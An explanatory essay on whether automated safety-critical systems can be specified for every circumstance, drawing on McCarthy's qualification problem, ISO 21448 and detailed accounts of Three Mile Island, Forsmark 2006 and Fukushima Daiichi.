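# Whether automated systems in nuclear plants, surgery, trading and credit supervision can be specified for every circumstance

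## What it means to specify a system for every circumstance

An automated system acts on instructions, limits or learned patterns that its makers fixed before the event. A protection system in a nuclear plant shuts the reactor down when a pressure or temperature crosses a set value. A trading program sends an order when prices meet a condition that somebody wrote months earlier. A specification states in advance what a system must do and under which conditions. Whether people can write a specification that covers every circumstance the system will encounter matters most where a wrong action can kill people or lose a great deal of money.

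In nuclear power, the tsunami that reached the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011 was higher than the plant's designers had allowed for, and it flooded emergency generators needed for cooling. In surgery, a navigation system can show the surgeon's instruments on a brain scan made before the operation, but the brain shifts once the skull is open, so the scan no longer matches the tissue. In trading, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 400 million dollars in under an hour in August 2012, after it failed to install new software on one of its servers. In credit supervision, lenders' models were based on earlier recessions, when job losses led to missed payments, but in 2020 unemployment jumped while state support and payment holidays kept many borrowers up to date.

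"Credit supervision" covers two activities. Lenders use automated models to score applications, set credit limits and monitor accounts for signs of default. Public authorities oversee banks by setting capital rules, collecting regulatory returns and sending examiners. Both activities rely on measures, chosen in advance, of whether a borrower or bank will be able to pay its debts. Lending is already more automated, since a model can refuse a loan without human review, while people still make most of the judgements about whether a bank is sound.

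All four cases involve an unforeseen condition, meaning a situation for which the specification gives no response, or gives one that the people who wrote it would not have wanted. The second kind is more common in these cases. The reactors at Fukushima shut down when the earthquake struck, the surgical navigation display keeps drawing, Knight's servers sent orders, and the lending models produced scores.

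### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a system is specified for every circumstance can mean any of three things, some much harder to satisfy than others.

Coverage, meaning that the system has some response to every input, is easy to achieve. A single default rule is enough, such as "if no other rule applies, stop". But a default can be the wrong response, even when it is meant to be cautious. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes driverless taxis in San Francisco that stop when they meet a situation they cannot handle safely, and sometimes obstruct emergency crews as a result. The city's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of various kinds of interference, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody has shown definitively that any of these cases harmed a person.

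Correctness, meaning that the response is right in every case, is a much stronger claim. Testing software against its specification does not establish correctness, because the specification may be wrong. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson traces most software-related accidents to flawed requirements and lists three ways in which reliable software can still be unsafe. The software may correctly implement requirements that specify behaviour dangerous to the larger system. The requirements may omit something that safety depends on. The software may also do something that no requirement mentions.

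Another claim is completeness of inputs, which means that the system measures everything that matters. Correctness in the world depends on it, because a system responds identically to two situations that differ only in something it does not measure. If those situations call for different responses, the system gets at least one of them wrong, whatever rule its makers chose. For example, a navigation system that has only the old scan and the position of the instrument receives the same data whether or not the brain has moved, so no rule applied to those data can distinguish the two cases.

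### Why counting states does not settle it

A system can be specified for every combination of conditions without anyone reviewing the combinations one at a time. A common argument against full specification is that there are too many to review. Thirty yes-or-no conditions give 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion, and an engineer who reviewed one every second without a break would need 34 years. But a single rule that tests one condition ("if coolant pressure is below the limit, shut down, whatever the other twenty-nine readings") covers half of them, about 537 million. A second rule on another condition covers half of the remainder. After ten such rules, about a million combinations are left, less than a tenth of one per cent, and a default can cover those.

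Suppose instead that the right response changes whenever any one of the thirty conditions changes. Then any rule that leaves out even one reading is unreliable, and a table of cases needs all 1.07 billion lines. Yet a different kind of rule can describe the same responses briefly: act if the number of "yes" readings is odd. The length of a specification depends on how the conditions determine the right answer, so the number of states is a poor guide to that length.

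A specification can also cover infinitely many states. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives an example for a self-driving car in three statements: the system operates only on motorways, pedestrians are prohibited there, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. Speed can take infinitely many values in that range, and the statements cover them all. In Shakeri's formal version, each statement restricts an attribute, such as road type, the presence of a pedestrian or speed, and the domain consists of every combination of values the attributes can take.

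The difficulty is in choosing the attributes. Shakeri notes that one standard may include the type of asphalt because it affects handling, while another omits it as too fine a detail. An omitted attribute appears in no combination, so a search through all the combinations will never find it. The survey *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) similarly traces an unknown dangerous scenario either to an unknown combination of known factors, such as heavy rain, glare and a car cutting in, or to a factor that nobody had listed. Computing power helps with searching the combinations but does not supply a factor missing from the list.

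Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) go further in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*. They argue that anything physically possible can happen, so every division of the surroundings into relevant and irrelevant parts is wrong, even though engineers need such a division to write a finite specification. Their examples of what a designer might overlook on a motorway include cyclists and pedestrians, who are legally prohibited there. Shakeri's deliberately simplified example shows how easily this happens. His wording says that pedestrians are prohibited, but his formula treats them as absent, which the law can't guarantee because it depends on the road itself.

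"Wrong" is perhaps too strong a word for some of these divisions, since one that leaves out falling meteorites may serve for the whole life of a car. But Marko and colleagues are right that nobody can prove a division adequate using only the categories it contains. They add that what counts as an adequate division changes over time, as it did when electric scooters appeared on city streets and when pedestrians began wearing face masks that software trained on bare faces had not seen.

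### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, met the same difficulty in logic. He wanted a program that held general knowledge as sentences and deduced from them what to do. It needed sentences giving the conditions under which an action succeeds, but the list of conditions had no end. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His example is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, "and yet anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements".

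McCarthy made the point again with an old puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a solver who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle does not rule one out. If the bridge is excluded, the solver suggests a helicopter. When told the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. These objections are silly, but the wording of the puzzle does not exclude them either.

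McCarthy's remedy was circumscription, a formal rule of conjecture. Roughly, it lets us assume that the only things with a given property are those that must have it given the known facts. If the facts state that A, B and C are blocks, we can conclude that there are no other blocks. Similarly, if the known facts don't require that anything prevents the use of the boat, we can conclude that the boat is usable. A new fact can overturn such a conclusion, whereas in ordinary deduction new premises never overturn what has already been proved. Logicians call reasoning that can be revised in this way non-monotonic.

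Circumscription lets a program act without an endless list, but it does not guarantee that the list was long enough. According to McCarthy, the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Convention guarantees this in a puzzle, but a person on a real river bank has to treat the conclusion as a hypothesis. McCarthy also rejected the suggestion that probabilities would remove the difficulty, arguing that people settle on the normal reading before they have thought of the bridge or the monster, and so have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

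McCarthy claims that a complete specification is impractical, not that it is impossible, and his claim applies more strongly the more open a system's surroundings are. A program that plays chess on a screen receives all the relevant information, because the rules of chess define what is relevant. An emergency pump needs power, water, an open valve and a clear inlet, and an experienced engineer can always add another condition.

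### Drawing a boundary

Engineers cannot list every circumstance, so they define a set of conditions and promise that the system will work under them. In nuclear power, these conditions are called the design basis. They are the events and loads that engineers design a plant to withstand and that a regulator accepts when it licenses the plant. These include rare and violent events, such as an earthquake of a stated strength or the rupture of a large coolant pipe.

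The boundary for a self-driving car, and for automated systems more widely, is the operating domain, meaning the conditions under which the makers design and test the system to work. The car industry calls this the "operational design domain" and may restrict it by weather, place, time of day or kind of road. A car that reaches the edge of its operating domain can, in principle, stop driving, whereas a coastal power station cannot move away when the sea rises above its design basis.

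The promise also assumes that something keeps the system inside the boundary. Koopman and Widen observe that people have traditionally done this, as when a pilot declines to fly into extreme weather. A driverless car has to rule out unsuitable trips itself. It also needs an acceptable response when conditions suddenly push it out of its domain, as an unforecast cloudburst can.

That response should end in a safe state, a condition in which the system can stop or wait without causing serious harm. Some machines can reach one easily. For example, a lift that stops between floors is mostly a nuisance. Others have to keep working to stay safe. Nuclear fuel gives off heat long after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor that has shut down still needs cooling. A surgical robot can stop moving, but an instrument may still be inside the patient. If a trading program stops sending orders, its owner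 still holds whatever it has bought.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The fullest official treatment of these gaps is a car industry standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It deals with cars that cause danger although nothing in them has broken. Such a car may perceive its surroundings badly, cope poorly with variations in sensor data, or make an unexpected decision. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems and assumes that the intended function is safe, an assumption ISO 21448 drops.

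The standard attributes such behaviour to two kinds of insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. ISO defines an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete, contributing to either a hazardous behaviour" or a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse when some condition on the road triggers it. The word "possibly" means that the definition also covers a specification that is complete but wrong. One example is a cruise control whose specification of following distance is incomplete, so that the car drives too close to the one ahead. Another is a specification that omits an uncommon road sign. Under the standard, either kind of insufficiency may be unknown at a given point in a system's life.

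ISO 21448 then sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Scenarios in area 1 are known and not hazardous, those in area 2 known and hazardous, those in area 3 unknown and hazardous, and those in area 4 unknown and not hazardous. Developers must evaluate and reduce the risk in area 2 directly. For area 3 they must argue, largely from test statistics, that the remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand. Scenarios change area when they are discovered. For example, a pedestrian in a reflective costume belongs to area 3 until a test car fails to brake for one, and to area 2 from then on.

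The scheme includes unknown scenarios but does not measure them. The review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023; SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality") points out that the standard suggests sixteen methods of evaluating the remaining risk but none for finding how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of an area in the standard's diagram represents the number of scenarios. That number would not be enough to determine the risk, because one common scenario can carry more risk than a thousand rare ones.

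More fundamentally, Koopman and Widen object that the standard, though it provides for improvement after release, presumes developers will have dealt with enough scenarios beforehand to make the risk acceptable on the first day. That may fail if the danger is spread over a very large number of very rare hazards. If there were 10,000 separate hazards and a car met each one once in ten million hours of driving, it would meet one of them every thousand hours on average. Finding and fixing a hundred of them would take a great deal of work and remove only one per cent of the risk. How much testing before release can achieve therefore depends on whether hazards on real roads are spread this way, which is a question of fact. The same arithmetic applies to the methods engineers use to look for unlisted hazards.

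### Three ways of meeting the unforeseen

An unforeseen condition can get past a system at three different points, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The system may not sense a condition because it is out of the sensor's range, something hides it, or nobody fitted an instrument that would register it. In one accident that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi, which braked hard but hit her. After the taxi stopped, its software lost track of her. Pulling over is a sensible response to a collision when nobody is under the car, but the taxi did so with her underneath.

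A system can also sense a condition and misread it. ISO gives the example of an emergency brake on a motorway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Koopman and Widen describe a driverless taxi that drove into the articulated bus it was following. It had tracked the front half of the bus and disregarded the back half, which its sensors had detected. They also warn that software trained on examples may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person, if few people in the training data wear yellow.

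In the remaining case, the system detects that something is out of the ordinary but has no planned response to it. A line of driverless taxis once stopped in San Francisco after losing communications, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile network. The loss of signal was easy to detect, but the cars had no better response than to stop where they were.

The system can signal that it needs help, by stopping or handing control to a person, only in this last case. A misreading sets off no alarm because the system can't distinguish it from an ordinary reading, and the system can't react to a condition that no instrument registers. Detecting either problem requires a separate source of information, such as a second instrument that works on a different principle or a person who can see the road.

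## Three Mile Island, 1979: procedures written for named accidents

On 28 March 1979, operators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania turned down the emergency cooling of a reactor that was losing water. The accident had begun with a fault the designers had planned for, and the automatic protection responded largely as intended. The operators intervened because their training had led them to misread an instrument. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reconstructed the morning's events in *The Need for Change* (1979).

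### The accident

Unit 2 was a pressurised water reactor. Pumps drove water through the core under so much pressure that it stayed liquid at about 600°F (315°C). The hot water then passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drove the turbine.

The feedwater pumps stopped just after four in the morning, with the reactor at 97 per cent power. Heat no longer left the reactor system, so its water warmed and expanded and the pressure rose. Within a few seconds a relief valve opened to let off steam, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed about thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

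A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical power that opened it, so it went out when the control system cut that power. No sensor measured the valve's actual position. As a result, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

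The emergency feedwater pumps had also started automatically, but somebody had left valves closed on both of their pipes, and an operator didn't notice for eight minutes. The Kemeny Commission thought this had little effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion in a control room where more than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes.

After about two minutes, the pressure had fallen far enough to start high-pressure injection, the emergency system, which pumped roughly 1,000 gallons of fresh water a minute into the reactor. About two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one injection pump and reduced the flow from the other.

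The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first hundred minutes about 32,000 gallons escaped through it, more than a third of the water in the reactor system. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, so on these figures full injection would have replaced the water about three times as fast as it was escaping. The main circulation pumps were soon moving a mixture of steam and water, which made them vibrate, and the operators switched them off in two pairs to prevent damage. Steam and water then separated, and the top of the core boiled dry. A supervisor arriving for the next shift closed a backup valve on the same line, but by then the fuel was badly damaged. About half the core eventually melted.

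The containment building held, and the commission expected the radiation that escaped to have a negligible effect on people's physical health. It also concluded that the event would have been minor if the operators had left the injection running.

### What the water level normally means

Frederick told the commission that he cut the injection because the water level in the pressuriser was rising fast. The pressuriser is a tall tank connected to the pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor. It holds water with a cushion of steam above, which sets the pressure of the whole system. According to the NRC, the steam bubble at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, fills 700 cubic feet at about 2,150 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

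In normal running, this bubble is the only steam in the reactor system. The rest of the system is full of liquid, so the level in the pressuriser rises and falls with the total amount of water. Operators used this level to judge the whole system, and they had little other information. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* notes that no instrument showed the level of coolant in the core.

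The operators had also been trained to keep the pressuriser from filling with water, and they applied this rule. If it fills, the cushion disappears and the system "goes solid", as they put it. Water barely compresses, so a small change in temperature or volume then causes a large change in pressure, which can damage pipes and valves.

But the level is a guide to the total amount of water only while there is no steam outside the pressuriser. The relief valve sat on top of the pressuriser, so when it stuck open, steam escaped from the top and water rose from below to replace it. The falling pressure also lowered the boiling point. At 2,150 psi water boils at about 647°F, some 40 degrees above the normal temperature of the water leaving the core. At 1,300 psi it boils at about 577°F. Once the pressure had fallen that far, the water in the reactor and its pipes began to turn to steam. Steam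 takes up much more room than water, so it pushed still more water up into the pressuriser, and the level rose while the core was losing its coolant.

The operators expected a loss of coolant to lower both the pressure and the level, and the plant's procedure for that accident listed both as signs. Their simulator could not reproduce falling pressure with a rising level. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, and one procedure listed 200°F there as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak had kept that pipe close to 200°F for some time, and the staff had stopped treating the reading as a warning.

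The commission thought the operators should have recognized from the low pressure and steady temperature that they were losing coolant. It also found the relevant procedures so confusing that they could be read as supporting what the operators did. Both findings seem accurate to me, but the second matters more for designing procedures, because another crew had already made the same mistake.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

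On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, Davis-Besse lost feedwater and its relief valve stuck open. The NRC included the event in a catalogue of those that might have led to worse accidents. According to its entry, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a false signal closed a feedwater valve, and the relief valve opened and closed nine times before it failed. Within six minutes the reactor's water had reached its boiling point, and the pressuriser level rose to its maximum.

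The Davis-Besse operators also cut back the injection. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes according to Kemeny's commission, or about 25 according to the NRC entry, and closed the backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent power, so its fuel gave off much less heat after shutdown than the fuel at Three Mile Island and was not damaged. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse that day, describes the start of the two events as almost identical.

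Several people understood the danger. Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, proposed in November 1977 that the company give its customers clearer instructions about injection. His colleague Bert Dunn warned in a February 1978 memorandum that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Dunn proposed a rule that did not mention the pressuriser level and told operators to leave the injection on until the low-pressure pumps had, for ten minutes, supplied more water than the high-pressure pumps could, or until pressure and temperature had both returned to normal.

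The company's customer service department worried that this rule might fill the system completely with water. It asked another department to settle the matter in August 1978 but had received no answer by the time of the accident. An NRC staff member had written in January 1978 that a misleading pressuriser level could lead operators to stop injection too early, but the agency did not send the note to the plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pursued concerns about Davis-Besse for more than a year before raising them with two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident.

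The operators in the Three Mile Island control room had not foreseen the condition, but engineers elsewhere had, and they had drafted a usable instruction thirteen months earlier. The manufacturer and the regulator lacked a dependable way to turn one plant's experience into another plant's procedures, so better analysis would not have helped much.

### From naming the accident to protecting the core

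The procedures of 1979 were event-based. Each covered one accident, such as a broken steam pipe or a loss of coolant, and listed its signs and then the actions to take. Operators had to work out which accident they faced before they could choose a procedure. This works badly when several things fail together. If a plant has procedures for twenty events, those events can combine into 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and nobody writes a procedure for each combination.

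After the accident, the NRC's *Task HF4* aimed to give operators procedures for controlling an upset "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event". Guidelines followed in 1982, and the NRC's *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages* describes them as covering a broad range of accidents and multiple equipment failures. In a draft review plan twenty years later, the NRC (2002) still asked plants without generic guidelines to order their steps so that they work before anyone has made a diagnosis.

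Procedures of this kind are called symptom-based or function-based. They start from a short list of functions that keep radioactive material inside the plant. The version for reactors made by Westinghouse, the largest American manufacturer, has six: keeping the chain reaction stopped, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building and keeping enough water in the system. Operators check the functions repeatedly in that order and restore any that are failing.

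Suppose a crew sees a pressure of 1,300 psi, a temperature of 577°F in the water leaving the core, and a pressuriser that is nearly full. With event-based procedures, they look for an accident that matches the readings. The low pressure fits a loss of coolant, but the high level does not. A stuck relief valve would explain both, but the panel light suggests the valve is closed. The readings seem to fit a system with too much water, so the crew reduces water injection.

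With symptom-based procedures, the crew first confirms that the chain reaction has stopped, then compares the water's temperature with its boiling point at the present pressure. The water is at 577°F, which is also its boiling point at 1,300 psi, so the margin is zero. Shortly after the accident, the NRC told plants of this type to keep injecting water until the low-pressure pumps had taken over or the water was at least 50 degrees below boiling, a rule that closely resembles the one Dunn had proposed. The crew therefore leaves the injection at full flow, however high the pressuriser level. They still have to find the leak, but the core stays covered while they look.

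### What the newer procedures still assume

The comparison with the boiling point depends on correct readings of pressure and temperature. At Three Mile Island, thermometers stood just above the core, but the plant computer printed question marks for anything over 700°F. When technicians measured the signals by hand, some readings were above 2,000°F, but their supervisor disbelieved these because others were implausibly low. The NRC later required plants to install a display showing how close the coolant was to boiling, a direct indication of the relief valve's position and better means of detecting an uncovered core. These additions address the instrument problems that misled people in 1979, but they need electrical power, which the operators at Fukushima lost in 2011 along with most of their readings.

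The list of functions must also be complete, and its items can conflict. Cold injection water protects the core, but at high pressure it can crack a reactor vessel that years of radiation have made brittle. A rule based only on core cooling would not account for this danger, so protecting the vessel is a separate item on the list. The list is much shorter than a catalogue of accidents and easier for engineers to review, but they have no proof that it is complete.

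Some accidents also look alike at first but need different treatment. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* accepts that the newer approach can work in theory, but warns that different accidents may show the same symptoms. A burst pipe inside the containment building and a burst tube in a steam generator both lower the pressure and drain the system. The crew should keep injecting water if a pipe has burst. But if the break is in a steam generator tube, injection drives radioactive water into the generator, from which it can reach the open air, so the crew has to isolate that generator, lower the pressure and stop injecting as soon as it is safe.

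Diagnosis has therefore remained part of the operators' work. In *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues describe two tracks at Point Lepreau, a Canadian plant. Operators use an event-specific procedure if they recognise the cause and a procedure exists for it. They use the other track when critical safety parameters have left their set limits. This division seems sensible because a correct diagnosis allows a more precise response, and a crew that cannot identify the cause is no longer left without instructions. A confident but mistaken diagnosis remains dangerous unless the crew keeps checking the safety functions while following the event-specific procedure.

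Some of the evidence on how crews perform with the newer procedures comes from simulators. At the Halden laboratory in Norway, researchers tested fourteen crews of licensed operators on a simulated burst in a steam generator tube. In the basic version, thirteen crews isolated the damaged generator within the researchers' limit of 20 minutes. In a harder version, a steam pipe also broke and the usual radiation readings did not reveal the burst tube. Seven of the fourteen crews missed a 25-minute limit, although all of them eventually isolated the generator. The crews had the same procedures both times, so the difference lay in how clearly the plant's condition matched the signs described in the procedures.

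The Davis-Besse plant lost all feedwater on 9 June 1985. As at Three Mile Island, the relief valve failed to close properly, but this time an operator promptly shut the backup valve. The plant's procedure also told the crew to cool the core by injecting water and venting it through the relief valve if both steam generators ran dry. According to the NRC's investigators, the shift supervisor held off because this would have spilled radioactive water inside the containment building and he expected feedwater to return soon. It did, and the core was not damaged. The instruction covered the situation without requiring anyone to identify the accident, but an experienced operator still weighed the consequences of following it and chose to wait.

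## Forsmark 2006 and Fukushima 2011: automatic protection outside its design basis

The reactor at Three Mile Island kept its electricity supply throughout the accident, but at Forsmark in Sweden in 2006 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the supply failed and disabled much of the automatic protection. Safety circuits at both plants responded to losing their own power as they would to an emergency in the reactor. At Forsmark they released steam unnecessarily, and at Fukushima they closed valves on the only cooling system that could have run without electricity.

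### Forsmark: one surge, four trains

Forsmark 1 is a boiling water reactor, in which water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbines. Its safety equipment draws power from four parallel supply lines, or trains, labelled A to D, and any two are enough. Each train has a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply. The uninterruptible supply charges a battery from the normal supply and converts the battery's direct current (DC) back into alternating current (AC), so instruments and controls keep working in the seconds before the diesel takes over.

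On 25 July 2006, maintenance work in the switchyard outside the Forsmark plant caused a short circuit. According to KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear companies' training body, a protective device should have isolated the fault in a tenth of a second, but the workers had misjudged how to set it up for the job. The voltage dropped, and controllers on the plant's generators raised it to compensate. When the plant then disconnected itself from the grid, the voltage overshot to about 120 per cent of normal.

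The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009) gives the fullest account of what followed. Within two seconds the surge shut down the uninterruptible supplies in trains A and B. The makers had set the supply units to trip at a lower voltage than the battery chargers, so the units tripped first and disconnected their batteries. If the chargers had switched off first, the batteries could have kept supplying the equipment.

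All four diesel generators started. The control system would connect a generator only after confirming that it was running at the right speed, but the speed gauge took its power from the uninterruptible supply, which the generator was meant to back up. That supply had failed in trains A and B, so their generators ran without feeding anything.

The surge also triggered the safety logic, which acts when at least two of four measuring channels signal danger. A channel that loses power counts as signalling danger, so that a broken wire can't hide a real emergency. Trains A and B had lost power, so two channels signalled at once. The logic shut the reactor down completely, as its designers intended. It also opened some relief valves, which let out more steam than necessary. The pressure fell from 70 bar to 6 bar within half an hour, and the water level dropped to 1.9 metres above the top of the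 core before pumps in trains C and D brought it back up.

American engineers had already found this weakness in 1992 at the Millstone 2 plant, where losing a single power train could set off the same kind of two-out-of-four logic. The NRC alerted other American plants, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency could not establish that every other country had acted on the finding.

### What the operators could see

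The control room lost its video screens and much of its instrumentation. For half of the control rods, no signal showed whether they had gone into the core. The shift manager followed emergency procedures that start from the state of the reactor, like the symptom-based procedures written after Three Mile Island, and used neutron detectors to confirm that the chain reaction had stopped.

According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the operators noticed after 22 minutes that the plant's ordinary circuits had power from a separate 70-kilovolt line, and they closed breakers to feed trains A and B from it. In one passage, KSU says they connected the two disconnected diesel generators instead. In both accounts, the missing displays came back at once and the water level soon returned to normal.

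KSU credits the crew with keeping control throughout, while the German federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, records that for more than 20 minutes they did not fully control the reactor. These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Automatic systems in trains C and D kept the core covered without operator action, in line with a Swedish design rule that operators should not have to act in the first 30 minutes. But for most of that time the crew lacked some of the information they would have needed if those trains had also failed.

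It is not entirely clear why trains C and D survived. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency attributes it to "pure chance", meaning small random differences in the protective settings. KSU thinks small differences between the circuits probably made the surge weaker in C and D. Neither attributes their survival to deliberate design. A review by the Swedish technical university KTH, *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (August 2006), objected that the supplier's investigation did not fully explain why two of the four units had failed.

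The plant's operator and SKI, the Swedish nuclear regulator at the time, judged that even if all four trains had been lost, the crew could have connected the ordinary supply in time to protect the core. If the 70-kilovolt line had also been without power, the crew would have needed to find another source within 40 to 60 minutes, and some fuel damage could have followed. A meltdown would have become very probable if they had been unable to start restoring power within eight hours.

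### Common-cause failure

Four trains protect a plant well against the breakdown of any one of them, but much less well against a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each train fails once in every hundred times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in a hundred million times. If instead five per cent of each train's failures come from something that disables all four at once, such as a surge, all four fail together about once in 2,000 times, and a fifth identical train would hardly improve the figure.

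At Forsmark the trains shared a grid connection and used the same make of power supply, with limits set in the same way. Until 1993 the plant had used motor-generators, in which an electric motor turns a heavy flywheel that drives a generator, and the flywheel stops brief surges from passing through. The electronic units that replaced them needed less maintenance but had no such buffer. Nobody had needed to specify the protection the old machines gave, and the engineers who chose the new ones did not analyse the worst surge they might meet. A second replacement went wrong in 2005, when technicians fitted new frequency relays that depended on the order of the three electrical phases. The technicians checked the order against the cable labels, which were wrong, so the relays responded late and prevented a quick transfer to the 70-kilovolt line.

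The industry's standards made the first mistake more likely. American, international and German standards commonly set the upper limit at 120 per cent of normal voltage, on the assumption that other devices would prevent anything higher. In May 2008 the Olkiluoto 1 plant in Finland recorded a surge of 150 per cent. Later investigations found similar weaknesses at other reactors worldwide, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2013).

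In the late 1990s, SKI's *Identification of Common Cause Initiators in IRS Database* drew attention to events that disturb a plant and also disable the safety system needed to respond. It traced many of them to support systems such as electrical distribution, and warned that most plants' risk studies modelled them poorly. This type of failure was therefore on record in Sweden before the Forsmark event, though not the particular surge, trip settings and speed gauge involved.

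After the event, the plant's operator corrected the trip settings and the phase order and moved the speed gauges to a DC supply (Forsmarks Kraftgrupp, 2016). In May 2013 the neighbouring reactor Forsmark 3 had a different fault, an "open phase", in which part of a three-phase supply is interrupted while the rest stays live. The Byron plant in Illinois had experienced one the year before. Lundbäck (2016), of the Swedish regulator, listed these events and concluded that "empiric validation of nuclear power plant safety is not OK". The criticism is fair, because this method finds each weakness only after a real disturbance has exposed it, but it's hard to see what could replace experience entirely. Specialists who met in Stockholm in 2007 to discuss Forsmark agreed that hidden common-cause failures can remain even after a comprehensive review. Digital protection software adds another source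 of these failures, because identical code in every train can contain identical errors.

### Fukushima: how the isolation condenser worked

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, a Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant, had two isolation condensers, A and B. Each was a large tank of water with tubes running through it. Steam rose from the reactor into the tubes, condensed there and ran back down to the reactor as water, while the water in the tank slowly boiled away into the open air. The steam and water circulated without pumps. According to the American Nuclear Society, such a condenser holds enough water for about eight hours, after which somebody has to refill it.

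Every condenser had four valves, two on the pipe that carried the steam out and two on the pipe that brought the water back. In each pair, the valve inside the containment had an AC motor and the valve outside had a DC motor. All four had to be open for the condenser to work.

The pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, and a break outside it could have released radioactive steam, so each pipe had a circuit to detect a rupture. Sensors compared the pressure on the inner and outer sides of a bend, since steam rushing towards a break produces an unusually large difference. If the difference passed a limit, a relay dropped out, signalling the valves to close. The relay also dropped out when the circuit lost its DC supply.

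For a pipe break this was a sensible choice. A detector without power cannot detect a break, and closing a condenser does little harm while the reactor has other ways of cooling itself, but in a complete blackout it has none. The main alternative at Unit 1 was an injection pump that ran on steam from the reactor, but its controls needed electricity, and according to the government Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* nobody could have started it after the tsunami. The detection circuit thus sent the same signal in two situations that called for opposite responses. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* describes the arrangement as "fail-dangerous" in these conditions.

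### Which valves closed

The earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut the plant off from the grid, and Unit 1 shut down. The condensers started automatically at 14:52, and the operators stopped both eleven minutes later. TEPCO maintained that they did so to keep the reactor from cooling faster than 55°C an hour, but several operators told the Japanese parliament's commission that they were checking for a leak because the pressure was dropping quickly. They then turned condenser A on and off by opening and closing a single valve, 3A, on the return pipe. Valve 3A happened to be closed when the tsunami flooded the plant's switchboards at about 15:37. Without power the crew could not reopen it from the control room, so both this valve and the automatic closure kept the condenser off.

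At 18:18 some DC power returned, and lamps in the control room showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. Nobody had closed 2A, so the rupture circuit had probably closed it. The operators opened both valves, but steam from the condenser soon died away, and at 18:25 they closed 3A again. Months later TEPCO measured the water in the tank at 65 per cent, against a normal level of 80 per cent, and concluded that the condenser could have kept cooling the reactor if 3A had stayed open.

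The official investigations disagree about the valves inside the containment. The government's committee found that the fail-safe had left every valve that was open before the flood "fully or almost fully closed". The Science Council of Japan (2017) also estimated that the isolation valves were almost completely closed. Parliament's commission rejected this explanation. It argued that AC power, which the inner valves needed to close, could not have outlasted DC power, because the AC supply charges the batteries. According to the commission, condenser A failed to respond that evening because hydrogen from the overheated core had blocked its tubes.

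The *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority, re-examined the question and found that the argument about the batteries did not hold, because floodwater could disable the DC switchboards while AC power was still on. The board that supplied the rupture circuits was in a basement room that flooded, while the board for the circuits that passed on the closing signal was one floor higher and stayed dry. The valves would close if the basement board failed while their motors still had power, but would stay as they were if the motors lost power first.

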